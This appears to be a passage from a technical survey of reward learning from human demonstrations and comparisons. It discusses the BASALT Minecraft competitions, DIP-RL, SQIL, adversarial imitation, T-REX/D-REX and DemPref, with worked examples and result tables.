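The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

An accuracy of 80% sounds high, but a model can reach it without knowing anything about the task. For example, suppose that 60% of the pairs come from the first two rules and 40% from the third. People, trained agents and random agents move so differently that a model might always tell them apart, whatever they were trying to do. If it only guessed on the remaining pairs, its accuracy would still be

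$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

Such a model would give all the agent's own clips about the same low reward, so the agent could not learn which of its attempts came closer to a waterfall. The third rule distinguishes between the agent's clips, but only by time, and an agent that has wandered for four minutes is no closer to a waterfall than it was after one. The team similarly suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

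Automatic labels helped Ibarz and colleagues in some games, but their reward model also learned from comparisons between clips of the agent, labeled using the game's real score. NotYourRL had no such labels. Its result is therefore evidence against relying on automatic labels alone, though not conclusive, because the agent may have had too little training. The team expected real human feedback to help but did not test it, so the result isn't evidence against learning from demonstrations and human comparisons together. Researchers later tested DIP-RL, a method that infers comparisons from demonstrations, on the simpler Minecraft task of chopping trees.

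### Starting from an agent that already plays

In 2021, much of the difficulty was getting an agent to move around competently. In 2022, the organisers gave every team a *Video PreTraining* (VPT) model that could already do this. VPT starts with recordings of contractors playing, in which their keystrokes and mouse movements are known. One model learns from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video alone, then labels a much larger collection of unlabelled online videos. A second model learns to play by imitating the actions in the labelled videos. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), about 2,000 dollars' worth of contractor recordings was enough to make the online videos usable.

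The organisers also supplied many more demonstrations in 2022. The competition retrospective reports over 600 hours, while *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) counts 361 hours in the released version. Cave demonstrations in that release average one minute, so the 40 to 80 recordings from 2021 would have totalled about an hour for that task. The 2022 results therefore show what teams could do with a large pretrained model and hundreds of hours of examples, rather than with a few demonstrations.

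All the agents in 2022 could explore the world. What separated them was whether they could place blocks and act coherently over time. These are the average scores, with two expert players and a random agent for comparison:

| Agent | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image recognition and VPT for movement | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar demonstration | 0.13 |
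| voggite | Cloning with extra weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | Cloning on top of VPT | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Demonstrations and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

GoUp used much the same approach as the previous year's winner. The team trained image models on about 26,000 labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote scripts for the rest. To build a house, the agent runs fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp had the highest score of any team on every task except finding a cave. On the house task, it scored 1.11, compared with 0.04 or less for every other team and 2.28 and 2.34 for the two human players.

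UniTeam's agent searches the demonstrations for its next move instead of learning a policy for the task. It uses VPT to convert its recent screens into a list of numbers, finds the moment with the most similar list, and copies what the player did next. It searches again when the two situations differ too much, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). The agent was the best in the competition at finding caves (0.56), but this method helped little with the tasks that require building.

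Cloning can miss actions that are rare but essential to a task. In 2021, the organisers' cloned agent had learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. A waterfall demonstration in BEDD averages 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps. If the player pours the water in one of those steps, a clone that never pours can still match the player on 99.94% of them. To address this, the voggite team gave rare actions more weight in training. It also programmed the agent to change its behaviour after certain actions, for example to start climbing down the mountain after emptying the bucket. The team came second on the waterfall task, scoring 0.43 to GoUp's 1.21.

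Two teams tried to learn a reward from people. KAIROS gave up its scripts and combined inverse Q-learning with a reward model trained on human comparisons of videos of the agent. It trained the agent's Q-values both to be high for demonstrated behavior and to predict the learned reward. KABasalt planned a similar combination but spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with standard reinforcement learning software. The judges scored both slightly below the cloning baseline, at −0.36 and −0.38. The advisers still gave them research prizes because they had done what the competition was meant to encourage.

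With these two low scores, the competitions produced no example of an agent that clearly improved through human comparisons. The scores don't show that comparisons are useless for such tasks, because both teams were also trying to make reinforcement learning work on a large pretrained model within four days of computing.

### What the judges recorded

BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, makes the recordings and judgements from 2022 available to other researchers. The demonstrations came mostly from 20 contractors, who earned 20 dollars an hour:

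| Task | Attempts | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 5,466 | 91 | 1 minute |
| Waterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 1.4 minutes |
| Pen | 2,708 | 89 | 2 minutes |
| House | 778 | 85 | 6.5 minutes |

Milani and colleagues count 95% of the attempts as successful, but this only means that the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. Nobody checked every recording. In one, the player ended the attempt after less than two seconds, probably by accident. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring, so these attempts would count as failures.

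The evaluation half contains 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents by 65 crowd workers. The workers also explained each choice in writing and answered further questions, such as which player seemed more human. Researchers can use these judgements as a fixed leaderboard and collect new ones only for their own agent.

The judges' detailed answers reveal weaknesses that a program checking only for flowing water would miss. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as reliably as human players did, but the judges rated it well below them on its choice of location and the quality of its photograph.

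Judging whole attempts takes far longer than judging the short clips used for Atari. Workers spent an average of 5.12 minutes on each evaluation, including the written explanation. At that rate, the competition's ten hours of feedback would yield about 117 comparisons, compared with about 7,500 at the Atari rate. A team could skip the written explanation or show shorter clips, but a clip of a few seconds rarely shows whether a wall will become part of a good house.

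Judges also often called a draw, doing so in 28% of cave comparisons and 44% of pen and house comparisons. In 2021, 80% of all comparisons were draws, but the organisers used a different group of judges that year, so better agents may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results on these tasks come from methods that use thousands of hours of video. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Mirror, which separates planning what to do from choosing which keys to press. A large video model takes in the game footage and predicts what a skilled player would see next. A second model chooses the keys that should make this happen. After each action, the second model is trained on the actual result, so every step provides a correct example of what some action does, even when the agent failed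 to follow the plan.

The second model is trained from scratch and needs no recorded actions or rewards. It practised each task for five hours of game time, or 360,000 steps. But the video model had already trained on about 2,900 hours of contractors' play and then on the BASALT recordings for the task. The training on contractors' play alone took about 4,700 hours on H200 graphics processors, while the competition allowed four days on one much older processor.

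Ryu and colleagues compare success rates for Mirror, earlier BASALT entries and newer agents. They score each attempt against fixed criteria, not by human comparison:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, no recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA (2025), a vision-language-action model | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
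| JARVIS-VLA (2025), a vision-language-action model | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp, partly scripted | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which matches the eleven test worlds that BEDD lists for each task. If each agent made one attempt per world, Mirror found caves nine times and UniTeam seven, too small a difference to show which is better. On the waterfall task, Mirror would have succeeded four times and UniTeam never. If the two were equally good, all four successes in the 22 attempts would go to the same agent about 9% of the time.

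Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to complete the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone, but the retrospective of the 2021 competition suggests that obsidian's agent did so earlier. It describes how that agent learned to place a waterfall, stay near it and end the attempt. Ryu and colleagues don't include obsidian's agent in their comparison.

The scores for houses depend heavily on the scoring method. GoUp's scripted agent succeeds in 91% of attempts by the fixed criteria, close to the human rate of 100%. But when judges in 2022 compared its houses with those of human players, the agent scored more than a point lower. Mirror's results don't include human comparisons, so they can't show whether its waterfalls are beautiful.

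Progress has been easier to measure on tasks with a clear goal, such as obtaining a diamond, which takes a long chain of steps. With recorded human actions, Mirror obtained one in 5.5% of its hour-long attempts, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, an earlier agent that learns a model of the game. Without recorded actions, Mirror never obtained a diamond but made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step in the chain, in 15.6% of attempts. Both versions needed a hand-written program to choose the next item to pursue.

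Other researchers are trying to automate the judging. *MCU* (2023) offers 3,452 small Minecraft tasks with an automatic scoring system that agrees with people over 90% of the time, and reports that leading agents struggle when tasks vary a lot. *MineExplorer* (2026) checks its rule-based scores against human judgements. People watched videos of an agent controlled by the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and judged whether it had completed each step of its task. Rule-based scoring works when a task breaks down into steps that are either done or not done, but it isn't suited to judging the beauty of a waterfall.

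## Chopping trees in Minecraft from 25 demonstrations: DIP-RL

In the 2021 competition, NotYourRL trained a reward model on automatic labels alone, but the model didn't visibly improve the agent. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) tried the main rule behind those labels again on a simpler Minecraft task, collecting wood from trees. The method, Demonstration-Inferred Preference Reinforcement Learning, learns a reward from comparisons. In the experiment, the program made every comparison by pairing clips of the agent with clips from 25 human demonstrations and always labelling the demonstration as better. In its best attempt, the agent collected four logs, the most the task allows, but a simpler method with no reward model collected more on average.

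### Three uses of the demonstrations

The demonstrations first help to train an image encoder. Each game image has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, and an agent needs a lot of experience to learn from so many. The encoder is part of an autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The agent and the reward model use this list. The team stopped training the encoder before the agent began to learn, because further training didn't help.

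Only about a tenth of the encoder's training images came from the 25 demonstrations. The rest came from BASALT's cave recordings, which were of a different task. The method therefore used much more human play than the 25 demonstrations.

The demonstrations also fill a fixed share of each training batch, much as in DQfD. The agent learns with soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm used in PEBBLE. The current reward model scores every step in the batch.

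Finally, the demonstrations supply the preferred clip in every comparison, so each pair includes a good clip even at the start of training, when the agent's own clips are usually all bad. DIP-RL trains its reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Novoseller and colleagues note that a person could label the pairs instead, but they didn't test this.

DIP-RL needed penalties on large network weights and large predicted rewards to keep training stable. One reason may be that the demonstration is always labelled as better than the agent's behaviour, so without a penalty, the model can always reduce the loss by predicting a larger gap between their total rewards. The loss is 0.13 when the demonstration's total is 2 higher than the agent's, and 0.007 when it is 5 higher.

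### Four logs in one world

The game gives a reward of 1 for each log, but the team hid this reward from DIP-RL and used it only to measure the results. The agent always started in the same place in the same world. The team also removed actions that the task doesn't need, cutting the button combinations from 8,641 to 24 and the camera movements from 121 to 9. This left 216 possible actions instead of about a million. Each agent trained for 800,000 steps, or about 11 hours of play at 20 steps a second.

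The team compared DIP-RL with cloning, with soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, and with soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which gives demonstration steps a reward of 1 and the agent's own steps a reward of 0. DIP-RL's best attempt matched the human players, who always collected four logs. SQIL's best was slightly lower, and the other two did worse. On average over training, DIP-RL collected 149.4% more logs per attempt than soft actor-critic, and SQIL collected 183.7% more, which made SQIL's average 13.8% higher than DIP-RL's.

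The best attempt is a poor measure of an agent's skill. If an agent has a 1% chance of collecting four logs in any attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The average is more informative, but it covers all of training, so it doesn't show how well each agent played at the end. Novoseller and colleagues describe one training run for each method and report that DIP-RL's performance varied a lot between attempts. They suggest the method may be sensitive to its settings or to how a run begins.

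Using a single world also makes the task easier, because an agent can learn the way to a few particular trees without learning to find trees elsewhere. The task isn't open-ended, since a program can measure success by counting logs.

DIP-RL's large lead over plain reinforcement learning shows that the demonstrations helped, but not that the comparisons did. All three agents that learned by reinforcement used the same encoder, but only DIP-RL and SQIL had demonstrations in their training batches. The team didn't test an agent with both demonstrations and the true reward. SQIL did at least as well as DIP-RL on average without learning a reward, so the experiment gives little evidence that the reward model helped. It does show that an agent can learn to chop trees in a familiar world from automatic labels alone, which is more than NotYourRL achieved on the BASALT tasks.

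### Fixed rewards of 1 and 0

SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the agent no reward for its own actions. The agent learns instead from rewarded demonstrations in its replay buffer, which make up half of every training batch. Q-learning passes those rewards back to the situations that lead to them.

Suppose the agent has strayed from the path to a tree. Cloning does not teach it how to return. If one step to the left would bring it back to a situation in the demonstrations with a value of 10, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ that step is worth $0 + 0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$, even though its own reward is 0.

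In a car-racing game, a cloned agent scored 698 from the usual starting position and SQIL matched the expert's 704. The researchers then turned the car 90 degrees at the start, which never happened in the demonstrations. The clone tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. SQIL steered back onto the track and scored 375, compared with the expert's 480.

SQIL needs the agent's own experience to do this. In a moon-landing game with unfamiliar starting positions, it landed successfully 89% of the time, compared with 47% when its training batches used steps from an agent acting at random and 12% when they included no agent steps.

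The fixed rewards become inaccurate as the agent improves. If the agent takes exactly the same step as the expert, the step has a reward of 1 in the demonstrations and 0 in the agent's experience. With equal numbers of each in every batch and equal weights, its average reward falls towards

$$\frac{1 + 0}{2} = 0.5$$

A step unlike anything in the demonstrations has a reward of 0, so the agent still has a reason to imitate the expert. Reddy and colleagues found that the falling reward did no harm if they stopped training once the loss reached its minimum. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) replaces the 0 with a reward between 0 and 0.5, depending on how closely the agent's step resembles the expert's.

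### A reward for passing as the expert

That resemblance score comes from adversarial imitation. In this approach, a neural network called the discriminator learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent then earns a reward such as

$$r = -\ln(1 - D)$$

A step earns a reward of 2.30 if the discriminator gives it a 0.9 probability of coming from the expert, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.1. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training as a loop in which the agent acts, the discriminator trains on the new steps and the demonstrations, and the agent trains on the new rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the agent's aim as fooling the discriminator.

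The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Ideally, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), training ends when the discriminator can't distinguish the agent from the expert and gives every step a probability of 0.5. Every step then earns the same reward of 0.69. A constant reward is fine for an agent that has finished learning, but a new agent would learn nothing about the task from it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also warns that GAIL's rewards may not match the true ones, even when they lead the agent to behave like the expert.

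*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) describes SQIL as roughly adversarial imitation with the discriminator's output fixed at 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) points out that GAIL and several similar methods all rank the expert above the agent. DIP-RL applies the same ranking to pairs of clips.

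### When the agent catches up

The rule of preferring the demonstration in every pair is nearly always right at the start of training. Once the agent is as good as the expert, most pairs are ties, and the rule mislabels them.

For example, suppose that the agent and the expert both chop exactly one log in every clip. The expert's camera shakes slightly because a person is holding the mouse, while the agent's is steady. The reward model scores a clip as

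$$\hat R = w_1 \times \text{logs} + w_2 \times \text{shake}$$

where shake is 1 for the expert's clips and 0 for the agent's. The logs cancel out, so the predicted probability that the demonstration wins depends only on the shaking:

$$P = \frac{e^{w_1 + w_2}}{e^{w_1 + w_2} + e^{w_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_2}}$$

With $w_2 = 0$, the model predicts a tie and has a loss of 0.69. Raising $w_2$ to 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, so the model learns to reward a shaking camera. If the labels were ties, the same change would raise the loss to 1.13, and training would push $w_2$ back to 0.

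Suppose $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 2. The agent earns 1 for chopping a log with a steady camera and 2 for shaking the camera without chopping anything. Once the agent has learned to shake the camera, training on the labels pushes the model toward another difference. If the only difference left is something the agent can't control, such as the lighting, nothing the agent does can remove it.

False labels cancel out if the model can't find any difference between the two sides, because similar clips then appear equally often on each. But a neural network can usually find a difference, especially when it has only a few demonstrations to memorise. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to a lifting task, the discriminator memorised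 the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and could recognise the expert perfectly from those alone. The agent did much better when its blocks started in positions taken from the demonstrations, which removed this clue.

If the agent becomes better than the expert, the labels are harmful because they rate the better behaviour as worse. The automatic labels in the Atari game Breakout penalised tunnelling in this way.

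In DIP-RL's experiment, the agent rarely matched the human players, so most of the labels were probably correct. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL collected fewer logs than SQIL because its reward kept changing during training. They also consider it an advantage over SQIL that DIP-RL can give a high reward to the agent's own good behaviour. This happens only because the network tends to give similar rewards to similar images, since every label on a clip of the agent's good behaviour pushes that clip's reward down.

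### Ways to avoid false labels

The simplest remedy is to label only early behaviour, while the agent is still clearly worse than the expert. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari by automatically labelling only the first batch of clips.

Żołna and colleagues instead used only the early part of each attempt, ending it when the discriminator's score had stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This left few successes among the examples of the agent's behaviour. The method worked for lifting a block, where the agent earned about 165 of a possible 200 points, but with the two irrelevant blocks present it earned only about 30. The team then trained the discriminator not to distinguish the first ten frames of the agent's attempts from those of the expert's, because neither has started the task by then. This raised the score to about 180. In the same setting, an agent with fixed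 rewards of 1 and 0 made no progress.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Suppose that 40% of its clips are successes, and that the average loss for calling a clip a failure is 2 for successes and 0.5 for failures. The average loss over all the agent's clips is then $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. The demonstrations are all successes, so the program can estimate the 2 from them and subtract the successes' share:

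$$1.1 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.3$$

Only the failures' share, $0.6 \times 0.5$, remains, so training no longer penalises the discriminator for recognising the agent's successes. Xu and Denil report much better results on robot tasks than with GAIL. But someone has to estimate the 40%, which changes as the agent learns.

Asking people is more direct, because a person can call a tie or prefer the agent's attempt. This takes a few seconds per comparison, which automatic labelling avoids. But people need to judge only the attempts that come close to the expert's, and the program can keep labelling the obviously bad ones.

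A program can also compare the agent's clips with each other. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) measures how far each clip advances along a demonstration and prefers the one that advances further. It uses several demonstrations because measuring progress against only one can penalise an agent that completes the task in a different but equally good way.

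### Rankings that point beyond the demonstrator

If people can rank the demonstrations against each other, an agent can learn to outperform the best one. Suppose three players collect one, two and three logs. A reward model fitted to this ranking will probably reward collecting logs, so it will predict a higher total reward for four logs even though nobody collected that many. Labels that only rank the demonstrations above the agent's attempts don't contain this trend.

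Rankings also remove some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, they rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which can't explain why one demonstration is better than another. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, each random comparison halves the set of possible weights on average. Removing 99% of them takes $\log_2 100$, or about seven comparisons. Real comparisons overlap and aren't random in this sense, so in practice it takes more than seven.

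T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) learns from ranked demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested it on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, which they ranked by true score. For most games, T-REX cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the 66 possible pairs of demonstrations and labelled each clip with the rank of the demonstration it came from. It then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, and trained an agent on that model's rewards. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, and it needs no labels while the agent trains.

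D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) ranks attempts at a task without needing a person to rank them. It clones the demonstrator and then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, assuming that more random actions make the play worse. In Atari, it used five noise levels and recorded 20 attempts at each. The five levels form ten pairs, and each pair gives $20 \times 20 = 400$ comparisons, so ten demonstrations produced 4,000 labelled comparisons.

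These are the average scores from the best of three runs:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
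| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX outperformed its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in six of these seven games and on two simulated robots. But the demonstrators were partly trained agents that played badly. The human expert in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments scored higher than either method in Enduro and Seaquest. In Q\*bert, D-REX's high score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

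Weak demonstrations are where these methods have the most to offer. Brown and colleagues' paper on D-REX proves that the agent will outperform the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_D > \delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J_D$ is the demonstrator's average return, and $e$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The term $\delta$ measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the best behaviour. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee requires a demonstrator who falls more than 2 points short of the best return. For a demonstrator closer to the best, it says nothing.

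T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, 63% to 88% of their answers agreed with the true scores, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ranking an agent's attempts from earliest to latest in its training also worked on the simulated robots, because later attempts were usually better.

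Neither T-REX nor D-REX solves the exploration problem. Trained on recordings of human novices ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games but not in Montezuma's Revenge. D-REX also needs a clone that plays clearly better than chance, because adding noise to random play produces no ranking. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex tasks. It also notes that both methods freeze the reward model before the agent starts training, so nobody corrects the model's errors when the agent reaches situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

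Sikchi and colleagues combine rankings with the rule that the expert's behaviour ranks above the agent's. Their reward model learns to give the worse behaviour in each pair a reward of 0 and the better one a fixed reward $k$, so the gap can't grow without limit as it can under the Bradley–Terry formula. Behaviour that appears equally often as the better and the worse one gets $k/2$. The training set can also include comparisons between imperfect attempts. With these comparisons, a simulated robot hand learned to turn a pen from a few recordings that didn't include the expert's actions, which earlier methods of this kind had failed to do.

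## One reward function fitted to demonstrations and comparisons: DemPref and LEOPARD

DemPref (2019) and LEOPARD (2025) fit one reward function to both demonstrations and comparisons. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, the agent learned mainly from the demonstrations and the reward model mainly from the comparisons. In simulations of DemPref, one demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons. People who trained a physical robot arm also preferred DemPref to learning from demonstrations alone. LEOPARD extends the idea to neural-network rewards and to demonstrations of failure, but its experiments used only feedback generated by programs.

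### A rough guess, refined by questions

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a method designed for robots that most people find hard to steer. The person first gives a demonstration, which makes some reward functions more likely than others. The person then compares pairs of trajectories presented by the robot until the details of the reward function are clear.

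DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that somebody has listed in advance, such as the distance to a target:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here $\Phi_1(\xi)$ is the total of the first feature over the trajectory $\xi$, and $w_1$ is its unknown weight. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which starts out uniform. After a demonstration $\xi^D$, the distribution becomes

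$$P(w \mid \xi^D) \propto e^{\beta^D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D)}$$

where $\beta^D$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta^D = 0$, the robot ignores the demonstration. The robot then updates the distribution after each comparison, using the Bradley–Terry model to predict how a person with given weights would answer.

Suppose an arm has to reach a target without hitting a box. The features are progress towards the target and clearance from the box. To keep the arithmetic short, we allow only three sets of weights: (1, 0) if the person cares only about progress, (0, 1) if they care only about clearance, and (0.7, 0.7) if they care equally about both. Each set starts with a probability of one third, and the person's reliability is 1 throughout.

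The person demonstrates a trajectory with a progress of 2 and a clearance of 1. Its reward is 2 if only progress matters, 1 if only clearance matters and 2.1 if both do. The probabilities are therefore proportional to $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^{2.1}$, or 7.4, 2.7 and 8.2. Dividing by their sum gives 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. The demonstration makes "only clearance" unlikely but barely separates "only progress" from "both".

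The robot now shows two trajectories. Trajectory 1 has a progress of 2 and no clearance, while trajectory 2 has a progress of 1 and a clearance of 3. Someone who cares only about progress would choose trajectory 2 with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^2) = 0.27$. The probability is 0.95 for someone who cares only about clearance and 0.80 for someone who cares about both. The person chooses trajectory 2, so the robot multiplies its three probabilities by 0.27, 0.95 and 0.80 and rescales them to add up to 1:

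| What the person cares about | At the start | After the demonstration | After the comparison as well | After the comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only progress | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Only clearance | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Without the demonstration, the same answer would have made "only clearance" the most likely explanation.

DemPref simplifies its formula for demonstrations by leaving out the division by a total over every trajectory that the person could have shown instead. Without that division, the result depends on where the scale of each feature starts. If the clearance scale started one unit lower, the demonstration would have a clearance of 2, and "only clearance" would get a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.15. Comparisons don't have this problem because only the difference between the two trajectories matters.

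### What one demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in three simulations: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a target with the seven-jointed arm of a Fetch robot. A program with known reward weights supplied the demonstrations and answered the questions. After one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref estimated the weights as accurately as it did without a demonstration after 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching.

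Demonstrations after the first helped less reliably. Three worked better than one in landing and, for the first ten questions, in driving. In reaching, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues suggest that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. The formula also compounds errors because it adds up the evidence from all the demonstrations. In the example, three copies of the same demonstration would cut the probability of "only clearance" to 0.02. If the person did care only about clearance, the robot would need many answers to correct the mistake.

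One version of the method keeps the demonstration in play during the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the best of the three takes its place in the next question. The probability of a ranking is the probability of picking the best of the three, times the probability of picking the better of the other two:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \xi_3) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}} \times \frac{e^{R_2}}{e^{R_2}+e^{R_3}}$$

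For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this is $0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$. The change helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, the robot then learned more from 10 questions than it otherwise did from 25. Some of this gain may come from the ranking itself, since Palan and colleagues found that ranking three trajectories taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

The team also asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. These amounts had worked about equally well with a simulated user. The robot then practised in a simulator with each learned reward, and the participants judged it in a layout different from the training one.

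The participants rated DemPref's robot as better at the task and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the box, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test layouts.

Participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to work out each comparison question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. No participant trained a robot with comparisons alone, so the evidence that adding a demonstration improves on them comes from simulated users.

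### Questions that a person can answer

One participant found it hard to tell what the robot's questions were about. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) traced this problem to volume removal, the rule that chose the questions. Volume removal favours pairs of trajectories for which the robot can't predict the person's answer. When the two trajectories are identical, the answer is as unpredictable as possible, and the team proved that no pair can score higher under the rule.

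They replaced it with information gain, which also takes account of how unsure the person would be:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the robot knew the person's weights. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half of the possible weights make the person certain to choose trajectory 1 and the other half make them certain to choose trajectory 2, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0, so the gain is 1 bit. Volume removal rates these two questions equally. In the example with the box, the first term is 0.97 bits and the second is 0.70, so the gain is about 0.27 bits.

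The team tested the two rules with 15 people in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and with 12 people on the physical arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they could also tell the options apart more often with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

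The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If someone sets the minimum information, in bits, that each question must be expected to provide, the robot stops when no question meets its minimum. With a minimum of 0.3 bits, it would not ask the question about the box.

### Why the demonstration comes first

Bıyık and colleagues also argued that the robot should collect demonstrations before asking for comparisons. The person chooses what to demonstrate, but the robot chooses which comparisons to ask for, so once it has seen the demonstrations, it can ask about something they didn't cover.

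Suppose eight rewards are equally likely, and the demonstration will rule out four of them, which provides 1 bit of information. If the demonstration comes first, the robot can then ask a question whose answer rules out two of the remaining four, for a total of 2 bits. If the question comes first, its answer might rule out the same four rewards as the demonstration. The demonstration then adds nothing, and the total is 1 bit.

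This reasoning supports their theorem that demonstrations should come first. The theorem follows directly when the robot asks a single question. When it asks several, it picks the best question at each step without planning ahead, and the team acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the best series of questions.

They checked the order in four simulations, with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 runs each. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm than changing the order, especially when there were few questions. The robot chose its questions from a set of 500,000, and the demonstration was whichever trajectory in that set earned the simulated user's highest reward, so the test doesn't show how well the order works with a clumsy demonstrator. The theorem also measures information, not human time, so starting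 with questions could still be more efficient for a person who needs half an hour to produce a decent demonstration.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People demonstrating a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget about a person sitting nearby. DemPref treats the cup's distance from that person as deliberate, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

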